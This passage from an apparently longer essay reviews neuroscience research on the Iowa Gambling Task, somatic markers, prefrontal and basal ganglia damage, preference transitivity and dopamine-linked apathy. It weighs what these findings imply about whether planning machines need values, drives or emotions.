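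Lin and colleagues think that players mainly respond to how often a deck wins. Decks B and D both win on nine cards out of ten. Win frequency could also explain why players prefer deck C to deck A, a preference that seems to show that they care about long-run results. In deck C's first ten cards, the $50 penalties only cancel the $50 payments, so a player who looks at the net result sees five wins and no losses, compared with five wins and five losses in deck A.

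Chiu and Lin tested this explanation by changing the amounts so that deck C's penalties came out as small net losses, while each deck's total stayed the same. Their 48 students no longer preferred C to A. They chose B and D over both, and a deck's long-run result had no detectable effect on how often they picked it. *Mirrored Prominent Deck B Phenomenon* reports that the pattern is mirrored when people play the reversed game, with frequent small losses outweighing rare large gains.

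Attention also affects which decks players choose. Hawthorne and Pierce (2015), in *Disadvantageous Deck Selection in the Iowa Gambling Task*, had some players monitor a series of numbers during the game. These players took more cards from deck B than players who could give the game their full attention, and were more sensitive to how often a deck lost but less aware of how much it lost.

Dunn and colleagues estimate that about 20% of healthy adults choose more from the bad decks than the good ones. Most of these people presumably keep their jobs and savings. A low score therefore isn't enough to show that someone has Elliot's problem, even if people who have it get low scores.

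### Damage in other parts of the brain

Fellows and Farah found that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, also did badly on the original game. Trouble with reversal didn't seem to explain their scores. Impaired working memory is a plausible explanation, because this region supports working memory and players have to keep track of four decks at once. But the evidence from healthy people is mixed. In studies that Dunn and colleagues review, holding a string of digits in mind impaired play on a harder variant of the game, but a demanding second task made no significant difference on the original.

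Other patients with frontal damage play the Iowa game normally. *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002) compared lesion groups and found no deficit in people with small injuries confined to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC. This is a problem for any account that gives this area the central role.

*The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 studies of adults with many kinds of brain injury, including strokes, tumours and blows to the head. The studies covered 994 people with injuries and 1,194 controls. Scores are the number of cards chosen from good decks minus the number from bad decks, out of 100 cards. Results varied widely between studies. In one, nine people who had had a stroke in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, averaged 4, while the controls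 averaged 23. In another, 15 people with prefrontal damage averaged 37 and their controls 26, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even the control groups' averages ranged from −3.5 to almost 32.

Moore and colleagues express the difference between injured and uninjured players as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means that the injured group did worse. They divided the game into five blocks of 20 cards:

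| Part of the game | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cards 1–20 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Cards 21–40 | −0.28 | −0.48 to −0.09 |
| Cards 41–60 | −0.49 | −0.73 to −0.26 |
| Cards 61–80 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.13 |
| Cards 81–100 | −0.47 | −0.66 to −0.28 |
| Whole game | −0.57 | −0.82 to −0.32 |

If scores are normally distributed, an overall *g* of −0.57 means that the average injured patient scored below about 72% of the controls. The two groups score about the same at first, then diverge once the controls begin to learn which decks to avoid. This fits a problem with learning from results, but many different problems would produce the same curve.

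The gap was −0.93 for strokes, tumours and other injuries without a blow to the head, −0.49 for head injuries confirmed by a doctor, and close to zero for self-reported head injuries. Moore and colleagues found no sign that the gap had shrunk in recent studies, so healthy people's preference for deck B does not seem to have made the game useless for detecting injury.

The overall estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Smaller studies reported larger deficits, a pattern that can arise when small studies that find no effect go unpublished. When Moore and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.20 and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The correction may be too large, since patients with severe, well-defined lesions are rare and tend to be in small studies. Moore and colleagues also couldn't determine whether the vmPFC matters more than other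 regions, because too few studies reported enough detail to compare injuries by location.

### Which of the four readings the game can test

The Iowa Gambling Task measures how well people adjust their choices when a deck that frequently wins turns out to lose overall. Attention, memory, and willingness to take risks or make an effort can all affect the result.

The patients' failure on the Iowa Gambling Task doesn't support the idea that Elliot had stopped ranking his options. Someone with no preferences would pick decks at random and score about zero, but the 1994 patients consistently took more cards from A and B, which means they ranked the decks wrongly. The results also don't count against Reading 1, on which a planner must rank its options somehow, because no one has been found who plays the game competently without a ranking.

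The results bear most directly on reading 2, which requires an internal value signal. If Fellows and Farah are right, the patients form values and act on them but revise them badly, and this alone can make a player lose even with intact intelligence. It doesn't follow that good play requires a value signal. A player could instead follow the rule "try each deck, and never return to one that has charged more than $250 on a single card". That player would leave deck A after five cards and deck B after nine, having lost $300 in total, then earn about $2,150 from the remaining 86 cards, all drawn from C and D. The player would win without estimating any deck's value, although whoever wrote the rule had to know the pay table.

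The game can provide little evidence about reading 3. The experimenter supplies the goal, so the game does not test whether a patient would pursue anything without an instruction. A player does need enough motivation to follow the instruction, and Dunn and colleagues suggest that some patients may not care about losing play money. But if apathy were the main problem, reshuffling the decks should not have corrected the patients' poor play.

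As for reading 4, a score doesn't show what the player felt. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, who failed the game after damage to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe. RMB's reactions to emotional pictures were normal, both in self-report and in bodily measurements. A person can therefore have normal emotional reactions and still play badly, though failing at a card game is not the same as going bankrupt. To connect the game with the body, the Iowa group had to record how much players sweated before each choice. The game can be played without a body, and researchers have since given it to language models.

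## Whether good choices depend on signals from the body

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on two fingers can register a slight rise in arousal that the person may not notice. Dunn and colleagues describe the Iowa group's use of this method in 1996 on healthy players and patients with vmPFC damage. Skin conductance rose in both groups after they won or lost money. The healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they took a card, and more strongly before a card from decks A and B than before one from C and D. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, which the Iowa group interpreted as a sign of a somatic marker left by earlier losses.

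### Choosing well before knowing why

The warning would be most useful if it came before the player understood the game. The Iowa group tested whether it did in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Ten healthy people and six patients with vmPFC damage played with electrodes attached. The experimenter stopped them after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew and felt about the game.

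Bechara, Damasio and colleagues report in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that from about the tenth card, the healthy players had met penalties but had no idea what was going on. Around the fiftieth they had a hunch about which decks were bad, and around the eightieth most could say which were bad and why. The group reported that the anticipatory responses and a preference for the good decks both began before the hunch.

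Three of the ten healthy players never fully understood the game but still played normally. Three of the six patients did understand it, yet they had no anticipatory response and kept choosing from the bad decks. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them. The patients' result is more striking because it reproduces Elliot's trouble in a laboratory, but it depends on only three people.

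### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open questions had missed much of what players knew. People may keep a tentative idea to themselves, or give short answers because they are bored. They put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would pick if they had to stay with one, and estimated each deck's average result, its payment, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and how large the penalties were.

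Maia and McClelland could then use a player's own figures to calculate what she should expect from a deck. For example, if she says that deck B pays $100 and that one card in ten costs $1,250, her answers imply an average of 100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −$25 per card. Because decks A and B are ahead early on, Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far.

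Each time the game stopped for questions, most players could identify one of their two best decks, and more players could do this than chose well. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Leaving aside cases that were obviously early luck, only two players ever chose well when neither their estimated averages nor the calculated ones supported the choice. One seemed to be picking cards at random, and the other had given a sound reason in words. Answering the questionnaire doesn't seem to have helped players learn the game, because the two groups played about equally well.

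Maia and McClelland also point out that the preference for good decks before the hunch stage was not statistically significant in the 1997 data, so the experiment's most famous claim had weak support even before anyone improved the questions. They accept that players may not have used what they can report when asked to make their choices. They argue only that unconscious markers aren't needed to explain how healthy people play.

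### The Iowa group's reply

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of how much the player knows. Players might understand the game early and still need the signal to act on what they understand. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat before choosing them.

Maia and McClelland had already suggested that knowledge might normally produce both the good choice and the sweating, and that the injury might cut the connections from knowledge to both. The two would then disappear together even though neither caused the other. Bechara and colleagues objected that the sweating begins too early in the game to result from knowledge. Dunn and colleagues doubt this, because Maia and McClelland's players already had some understanding after 20 cards. They also consider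 the reply a retreat, because the Iowa group had earlier stressed signals that work before the player knows anything.

After this exchange, the claim that people choose well before they know why no longer stands. But some patients knew which choices were better and still chose badly, and Maia and McClelland agree that this needs an explanation. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls and his colleagues found a similar gap in 1994, using a much simpler task. Patients with frontal damage could report that touching a certain pattern had stopped earning points, but they kept touching it. Healthy students in Maia and McClelland's experiment also didn't always act on what they knew, perhaps because they were exploring or enjoyed the risk. Neither motive seems likely to explain patients who keep losing until the game ends.

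### How closely sweating follows good play

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) pooled the studies that had measured anticipatory skin conductance in healthy players. In 15 studies with 1,147 people, skin conductance correlated with performance at r = .22 (95% confidence interval .17 to .27), so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. Nearly all of these studies used the difference between a player's responses to bad and good decks, so the correlation means that players with a larger difference tended to do better.

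The hypothesis also requires players in general to respond more before a bad deck than before a good one. There may well be such a difference, but it is tiny. Across eight studies with 678 people, it averaged r = .10 (.04 to .16). Two studies with 12 people each found very large differences, of .73 and .77, while the other six found small differences or none. The results were also lopsided in a way that suggests some studies without an effect went unpublished. Leaving out the two smallest studies would lower the average only to about .08, because a single study of 445 people has two thirds of the weight and found .09.

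Neither correlation shows that sweating guides the choice. In one version of the game that Dunn and colleagues describe, the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them than from the bad ones. This suggests skin conductance follows the size of the stakes. Damasio's group answered that markers can also be positive, so a strong response might encourage a choice as well as warn against it. That is possible, but as Maia and McClelland observe, the player would need another bodily signal to tell encouragement from warning, and Damasio's group had not found one.

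Timing is another problem, because skin conductance changes slowly. A response in the five seconds before a player picks a card may come after she has already decided which one to pick. When monkeys played a simplified version of the game, their responses came after they had decided, while they were waiting for the reward.

Jenkinson, Baker and colleagues, in *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making*, tested 41 healthy people and found no robust difference in skin conductance between good and poor players, and no effect in heart rate. The good players' skin conductance rose slightly before they chose from bad decks when they played for numbers on a screen, but not when the experimenter handed out and took back real cash. Nobody could keep the money in either version.

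### A test with changing odds

In the Iowa game, the bad decks have larger stakes and also start out ahead, so the effects of these features are hard to separate. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a simpler game. Players chose between two "money machines" and won or lost 10 points each turn. With one machine, they won half the time. With the other, they won 70% of the time for the first 40 turns and 30% of the time after that. In a second study with 200 turns, the chance of winning on that machine went back to 70% at turn 121. Each study had 36 players, who knew that the odds could change but not when.

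The players learned quickly. In turns 21 to 40 of the first study, they picked the better machine 13.8 times out of 20, compared with 10 expected by chance. The figure dropped to 8.2 just after the change and had recovered only to 10.4 by the end. In the second study, which gave players longer to adjust, the figure was 14.6 before the first change and 12.4 just before the second.

If bodily warnings produced this learning, players should have had stronger bodily responses before choosing the worse machine. This happened only in the first 40 turns of the first study, and the effect disappeared once Wright and Rakow accounted for how far the game had progressed. It never appeared in the second study, or after any change in the odds. Even the responses to results were inconsistent, since losses produced larger responses than wins in the first study but smaller ones in the second.

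These were small studies, so they could have missed a weak effect. The players also saw what the other machine would have paid, so they could do well with a simple rule such as "switch whenever the other machine did better". Still, they learned and partly relearned which option was better without any reliable sign of a bodily warning.

### People who get less feedback from the body

Recording sweat can only show what accompanies a good choice. A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. In pure autonomic failure, which begins in middle age, the nerves that control automatic responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate degenerate. Heims and colleagues tested patients with this condition in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004). The patients were no worse than healthy people at the Iowa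 game, at recognising facial expressions or at working out what others think. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients chose from the good decks significantly more often than the comparison group. A study of six people can easily miss a deficit, but missing one would not produce a significant advantage.

Dunn and colleagues also review a 2001 study in which North and O'Carroll gave the game to people with spinal cord injuries at the sixth vertebra in the neck. Such an injury blocks sensation from most of the body, and some studies have found that it makes emotions less intense. The injured players did as well as healthy ones.

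There is a little evidence on the other side. The Iowa group reported that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, nerve damage that reduces feedback to the brain, were mildly impaired on the game. When Dunn and colleagues wrote their review, the group had published this only in conference abstracts. Also, none of these conditions blocks all signals from the body to the brain. People with autonomic failure still get signals from their muscles, and people with spinal injuries still get them from the face, hormones and the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord.

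### Whether the as-if loop makes the hypothesis untestable

Defenders of the hypothesis can also appeal to the as-if loop, in which the brain imitates a bodily response without the body having to produce it. The patients had lived for years with normal feedback before they fell ill or were injured, so their brains may have learned to imitate these responses without it. Heims and colleagues suggest something similar.

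Dunn and colleagues complain that this makes the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove, because its defenders can attribute bad play to the missing feedback and good play to the as-if loop or some surviving nerve. But the hypothesis can be tested if its defenders say beforehand which loop a task depends on. Bechara proposed in 2004 that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. The Iowa game is deliberately uncertain, so on this proposal the people with autonomic failure should have struggled, unless signals from their muscles were enough. Their as-if loop may also have been impaired, since brain scans of 15 people with the condition showed reduced grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that help to represent the state of the body.

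Without a rule of this kind, the hypothesis is only that the brain learns which options have turned out well and uses this knowledge when choosing, which is compatible with most theories of decision-making.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, thinks it makes no sense for the brain to rely on bodily responses to judge value. To produce the right response, the brain must already have worked out whether something is good or bad. Sending that result to the heart or skin and then measuring the response would be slow and add errors. Bodily changes are also too coarse to guide choices, since measurements of them can roughly separate anger from fear but not much more. Rolls argues that the orbitofrontal cortex works out the value and passes it directly to the regions that select actions.

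The argument from efficiency is not decisive, because evolution produces plenty of roundabout designs, and a frightened animal's heart has to speed up anyway. The patients with autonomic failure are better evidence. Rolls still gives emotion a role in decision-making. He defines emotions as the states that rewards and punishments produce when a person or animal is acting for a goal, a definition that doesn't require any bodily response. He adds that once an action has become a habit, the situation can trigger it with little or no emotion.

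### What this means for a machine without a body

These results count against the bodily version of reading 4, on which a planner needs emotions that run through a body. People who had lost much of their bodily feedback could still learn which decks to avoid, so a machine's lack of such feedback is a poor reason to expect it to fail at the same task. The evidence is weaker for messier decisions. Players of the Iowa game can take their time and see their results as plain numbers, which makes explicit reasoning easier than in a marriage or a business partnership. The results don't count against the felt version of reading 4, because all of these patients still had feelings.

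The results from patients with autonomic failure are not evidence against readings 1 to 3 either. These patients preferred some decks to others, as reading 1 requires. Their brains presumably kept track of how each deck had turned out, which is the kind of internal value signal reading 2 describes. Anyone who explains their success by the as-if loop is in effect defending reading 2. Their illness also did not take away the lasting wants and aversions that reading 3 concerns.

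The three patients who understood the game but kept losing are more instructive for machine design, because they show that a correct judgement about the options doesn't automatically lead to the right action. Something has to connect the two. In people that connection may involve emotion, but in a program it can be a single instruction to take whichever option has the highest estimate.

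## Brain damage that unsettles preferences or removes initiative

A card game tests learning as well as preference, because a player has to learn what each deck is worth before she can prefer one. Researchers can remove the learning by showing a patient two familiar things and asking which he likes better. If Damasio was right that Elliot's injury stopped him from giving his options different values, the answers of people with similar damage should follow no stable order of preference.

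### Preferences that run in a circle

The usual test of such an order is transitivity. Suppose a man prefers a painting of a harbour to one of a forest, and the forest to a portrait. His preferences are transitive if he also prefers the harbour to the portrait. If he takes the portrait instead, no ranking of the three fits his choices, and a dealer can exploit him. He will pay a euro to trade the portrait for the forest, another to trade the forest for the harbour, and a third to trade the harbour for the portrait he started with.

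Fellows and Farah (2007, *Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making*) looked for circular preferences of this kind in people with vmPFC damage. The choices were between famous people, colours or foods, and involved no risk or prediction. The patients contradicted themselves more often than both healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012, *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*) found the same inconsistency in patients who chose as quickly as anyone else.

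Camille and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a method from experimental economics to measure how far people's choices of real food departed from those of someone maximising a fixed value. Patients with this damage departed further than healthy people did. If their preferences really were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), they would be a problem even for reading 1, on which a planner must rank its options somehow.

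### Circular or merely changeable

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) point out in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* that a person whose preferences are well ordered but shift slightly from moment to moment will also make circular choices. Suppose a woman chooses the harbour over the forest 80% of the time, the forest over the portrait 80% of the time, and the harbour over the portrait 90% of the time. If each choice is independent of the others, her three choices will form a circle 10% of the time. If she is less decided and the figures are 60%, 60% and 70%, they will form a circle 22% of the time, although she still likes the harbour best and the portrait least.

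Yu and colleagues therefore used a test that allows for changes of mind. It assumes that a person has a complete ranking whenever she chooses, but perhaps a different one each time. Call the harbour A, the forest B and the portrait C. In any single ranking, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true, so over many choices their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. The probability of choosing C over A is 1 minus the probability of choosing A over C, which gives

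P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The undecided woman scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5 and passes. A man who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 10% of the time, would score 1.7 and fail. His preferences would be circular no matter how often we asked him.

The experiment included 13 people with vmPFC damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. They chose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles at a time. To make the choices hard, Yu and colleagues picked artworks and chocolates that people tend to like about equally, and gave all the gambles the same average payoff. Each category had five items, which make ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times, usually over two sessions about a week apart.

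The vmPFC patients took a test in each of three categories, 39 tests in all, and none of these tests showed a significant violation of the rule. Six of the 90 tests on the other participants did, five of them from healthy people, mostly when they chose between gambles.

Only 5% of the possible patterns of choice among five items satisfy the rule, so passing is harder than it may look. But someone who tossed a coin every time would also pass, with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a pass does not prove that a person values anything. One patient's choices among the artworks were fairly close to coin-tossing. In each pair, this patient chose the picture they liked better overall only eight to 11 times out of 15. Another patient rejected the same artwork 59 times out of 60, which coin-tossing would almost never produce. In a separate set of choices, both patients had significantly more circles than healthy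 people.

To measure how changeable the patients' choices were, Yu and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up in small, noisy steps until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The groups differed only in the amount of noise, which was 0.12 for the vmPFC patients, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for the other patients. The vmPFC patients took 4.8 seconds on average to choose an item they generally liked less, compared with 6.4 for healthy people. Hours of deliberation, like Elliot's over restaurants, therefore don't look like a regular effect of vmPFC damage, at least for choices this simple.

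The extra variability is less certain than the transitivity. In the separate set of choices, where each pair appeared only once, vmPFC patients went against their own overall ranking about 10% of the time and healthy people about 6%, but people with other frontal damage did so 9% of the time. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) also describes a similar task with artworks in which vmPFC damage did not make preferences less reliable.

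Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, reviewed lesion studies published since 1990 and drew on this experiment. They think the vmPFC may not be necessary for rational choice but may keep preferences stable from one occasion to the next. They add that the inconsistencies in earlier studies were small and that patients could still make decisions readily. Other regions, which they think likely include the ventral striatum (part of the basal ganglia), may do enough of the valuing to compensate.

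### What the patients weigh differently

Even when the patients' values are orderly, they may leave out some considerations. Vaidya and Fellows describe a study in which people chose which political candidates to vote for. Those with vmPFC damage gave less weight than others to a candidate's competence, but about as much to attractiveness. With artworks, they gave less weight than others to emotional content, but as much to visual balance.

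Vaidya and Fellows suspect that the neglected qualities are ones a person has to infer from several clues together. In another experiment, patients chose between invented objects with several features. They chose correctly when each feature had its own value and the values added up, but had trouble when the value depended on a combination of two features. Elliot's business venture might have been a decision of this kind, since a promising offer should be judged differently when it comes from a man whose firm has just dismissed him.

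Damage can also reduce people's motivation to benefit others. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), 25 patients with damage to this region chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards for themselves or for someone else. They exerted less force than either comparison group when the other person benefited. This is a change in what the patients valued, which they could not have shown if they had been indifferent to everything.

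Prefrontal damage can also improve some decisions. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with ventromedial prefrontal damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, then bet money on the result. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, which is irrational if the odds haven't changed. The damage reduced such biases.

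Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) can also still learn what things are worth. Kumaran, Warren and Tranel (2015), in *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, gave 11 of these patients a reversal task with two patterns that won or lost points. The patients learned fairly normally from their own results. They learned less from watching a computer play, even though its results were just as informative.

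This doesn't fully fit with the review by Messimeris and colleagues, which found that such patients had trouble with reversals in most of the studies it covered. The review also describes a failure to adjust to a change in the person rather than in the world. After eating their fill of one food, vmPFC patients kept choosing the images that stood for it, because they retained the values they had learned but no longer adjusted them to their current appetite.

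### A store of values or a map of the task

These results could also be explained if the damaged tissue does not hold values at all. In 2014, Robert Wilson, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, works as a map of the task, tracking which situation a person is in, especially when they can't tell from what they see.

In reversal learning, for example, the two cards look the same before and after the experimenter swaps their values. A person with the map can treat "before the swap" and "after the swap" as separate situations, each with its own values, and can tell from a few losses which one she is in. Without the map, she treats them as one situation and has to relearn the value of each card. She would be slow to adjust even if the part of her brain that learns values were intact.

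In 2021 Niv and Benjamin Hayden went further and questioned whether any part of the brain computes economic values. Brain activity that rises with an option's value could reflect something correlated with value, such as attention. The brain might also learn directly what to do in each situation, which in reinforcement learning terms would be a policy without a value function.

Defenders of value coding can cite dozens of brain-imaging and animal studies, mentioned by Yu and colleagues, in which activity in this region rises with how much the person or animal wants something, across quite different goods. Messimeris and colleagues concede that such imaging results are only correlations. Vaidya and Fellows offer a more useful reply, reporting that signals in the orbitofrontal cortex tend to carry an option's features and identity, while those in the vmPFC tend to carry a more general value.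 Each side could then be right about a different one of these neighbouring areas. Evidence from patients can't settle this, because researchers usually count damage to either area as damage to the same region. Vaidya and Fellows also note that the map proposal could explain why patients have trouble with combinations of features.

Yu and colleagues take their result as evidence that the patients still choose by value, since following simple rules would not guarantee transitive choices. They are right that there is no guarantee, but some rules do produce transitive choices. Someone who always took the brighter picture would be perfectly transitive without liking any of the pictures.

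The 2014 proposal doesn't challenge reading 2, which requires an internal value signal, because a map helps someone choose only if another part of the brain assigns values to the places on it. But if Hayden and Niv are right, humans plan competently without a value signal, and reading 2 loses its best example.

### People who sit and wait

Damage deeper in the brain affects motivation far more than vmPFC damage does. According to Messimeris and colleagues, people with vmPFC damage adjust their effort to the size of a reward somewhat less than healthy people do, but damage to the ventral striatum and the nearby pallidum can abolish this adjustment. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* (2016) suggests this may be because the basal ganglia estimate the expected reward and use it to drive behaviour, while the vmPFC adjusts that estimate to the context.

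The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the most extreme result in 1981 and called it loss of psychic self-activation, also known as athymhormia or auto-activation deficit. The person no longer initiates anything, including thoughts. *Drowning Mr. M*, in Scientific American, describes a man who came within seconds of drowning because he had lost all desire to swim, although he knew that a few kicks would save him.

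Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening and good food. Small strokes damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. Over the next seven years he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat silently until the neurologist asked a question, then answered briefly and very appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He did not seem sad, bored or anxious. He got up and ate because he thought he ought to, and he occasionally taught, but only as a routine.

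The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high, but he did poorly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Elliot had passed easily. After 50 attempts he had not found even the first sorting rule. He may have had a reasoning problem, or the test may require some of the initiative he had lost, since the examiner says only whether each sort is right and the patient has to keep coming up with new ideas.

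Another patient in the same article, a 19-year-old woman, sat down on a bench in a village square one morning to rest before going home. Her parents found her there after sunset. A retired police officer with damage similar to the professor's had lost at least some of his preferences along with his drive. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he had once disliked with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites.

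Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients who lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities after damage to the basal ganglia on both sides. Some also had compulsions, which could be elaborate. One of Laplane's earlier patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Nobody had told him to count, so even in this syndrome some behaviour starts without a prompt.

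Most people with damage to these structures do not become like this. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, Bhatia and Marsden (1994) collected published cases and found abulia, a marked loss of will and initiative, in 28% of people with damage to the caudate nucleus but only 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which includes the pallidum.

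### How a patient called KD recovered

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports detailed tests of one such patient, KD. He was 41 when strokes damaged the inner part of the pallidum on both sides of his brain. He recovered physically within days, but went from exuberant to withdrawn. He lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. After moving house he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered", and he spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook.

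His IQ was in the normal range, and three questionnaires showed no depression. He scored 8 out of 12 on a measure of lost initiative and interest, where anything above 4 is abnormal. Unlike the professor's mind, his was not empty, but it was less active than before.

Adam and colleagues tracked his eye movements to test how strongly rewards affected him. In the first task, a light turned from red to amber to green, and he earned money by looking at a target as soon as possible after green. The reward fell quickly, from about 80 pence for an eye movement 63 milliseconds after green to about 9 pence at 280 milliseconds. An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, so to earn the large rewards a player had to start preparing before the light changed and risk a 10-pence fine for moving too soon. In the second task, he looked at targets to the left or right as fast as he could, but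 only one side paid. People normally move their eyes a little faster towards the side that pays.

KD took the tests before treatment, on levodopa, after four weeks without medication, and on ropinirole. The body turns levodopa into the chemical messenger dopamine, while ropinirole acts directly on dopamine receptors.

| | Early eye movements in the traffic-light task | Average reward per turn | Speed advantage for the side that pays |
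|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people, first session | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD after months on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD after four weeks without medication | about as few as before treatment | 14p | not significant |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

Before treatment, KD did what the experimenter asked at close to normal speed, but the prospect of money made almost no difference to him until he was on medication, when it made a large difference. On ropinirole he also talked more freely, took an interest in what was going on around him and found a job, and his apathy score fell to 4, which is normal.

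KD knew he was taking a drug, so his hopes may have contributed to his mood and job search, but they are less likely to explain a difference of a few hundredths of a second that disappeared when he stopped taking it. Practice doesn't explain the difference either, since his eye movements to the unrewarded side at first became slower on levodopa. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* (2016) adds supporting evidence from a more common illness, reporting that people with Parkinson's disease will make more effort for the same reward on dopamine medication than off it.

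Drive can also return while thinking stays impaired. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose brain was deprived of oxygen after a heroin overdose. He spoke and acted only when prompted, and he described complete mental emptiness. Levodopa didn't help. Between 15 and 36 months after the injury, his scores for lost drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and he began to choose films, go shopping and dream again. His reasoning scores hardly changed. His score on a test of abstract puzzles went from 99 to 92 (the average is 100), and he still recalled only 13 words on a memory test in which healthy people recall about 39. He still needed help with any complicated plan.

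KD lost his drive while his IQ stayed normal, and LD recovered his drive but not his reasoning. Together, the two cases are good evidence that drive and thinking depend on partly different circuits. LD alone is a poor example of intact thinking without drive, because his thinking was never intact.

### Whether they lack values or can't act on them

KD's indifference to money could mean that he no longer registered its value, or that he registered it but was not motivated by it. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) tested the second possibility in patients with auto-activation deficit. The patients squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one they produced different amounts of force on instruction, and in the other they could win more money by squeezing harder. Someone who can vary his grip when told to, but not for money, has the strength and understanding to do the task,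 but expecting a reward does not lead him to act.

Some people with milder problems with initiative still have goals. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) describes patients who talk about their plans and know what they want to do but can't get started. They have lost the drive to act on what most people would call their wants.

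Experiments on mice separate the ability to learn about rewards from the drive to seek them. In 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved, and they starved with food in reach unless the researchers gave them levodopa. Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues showed in 2005 that such mice could still learn. They gave the mice caffeine, which made them active enough to explore a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. When the mice later received levodopa, they went to the correct arm, so they must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

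The mouse result makes it more plausible that an animal can have information about what is good for it and not act on it. However, a mouse in a maze is very different from a professor who answers questions, and a lack of dopamine also impairs movement.

### Competence on request

Neither kind of damage produces a person who reasons without valuing anything. The vmPFC patients have less stable preferences and leave out some considerations, but they still rank paintings and learn which patterns are rewarded. Patients with basal ganglia damage are harder to judge. The police officer seems to have lost his tastes in food, but anyone who does well on an intelligence test still treats right answers as better than wrong ones. Giving such patients the 15 repeated choices that Yu and colleagues used would show whether they still have preferences when someone asks.

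The professor is better evidence against reading 3, on which competent planning needs standing drives. For seven years he pursued almost nothing on his own, yet he could still answer difficult questions well. His ability to reason on request with very little initiative makes his case relevant to AI systems that act only when someone prompts them.

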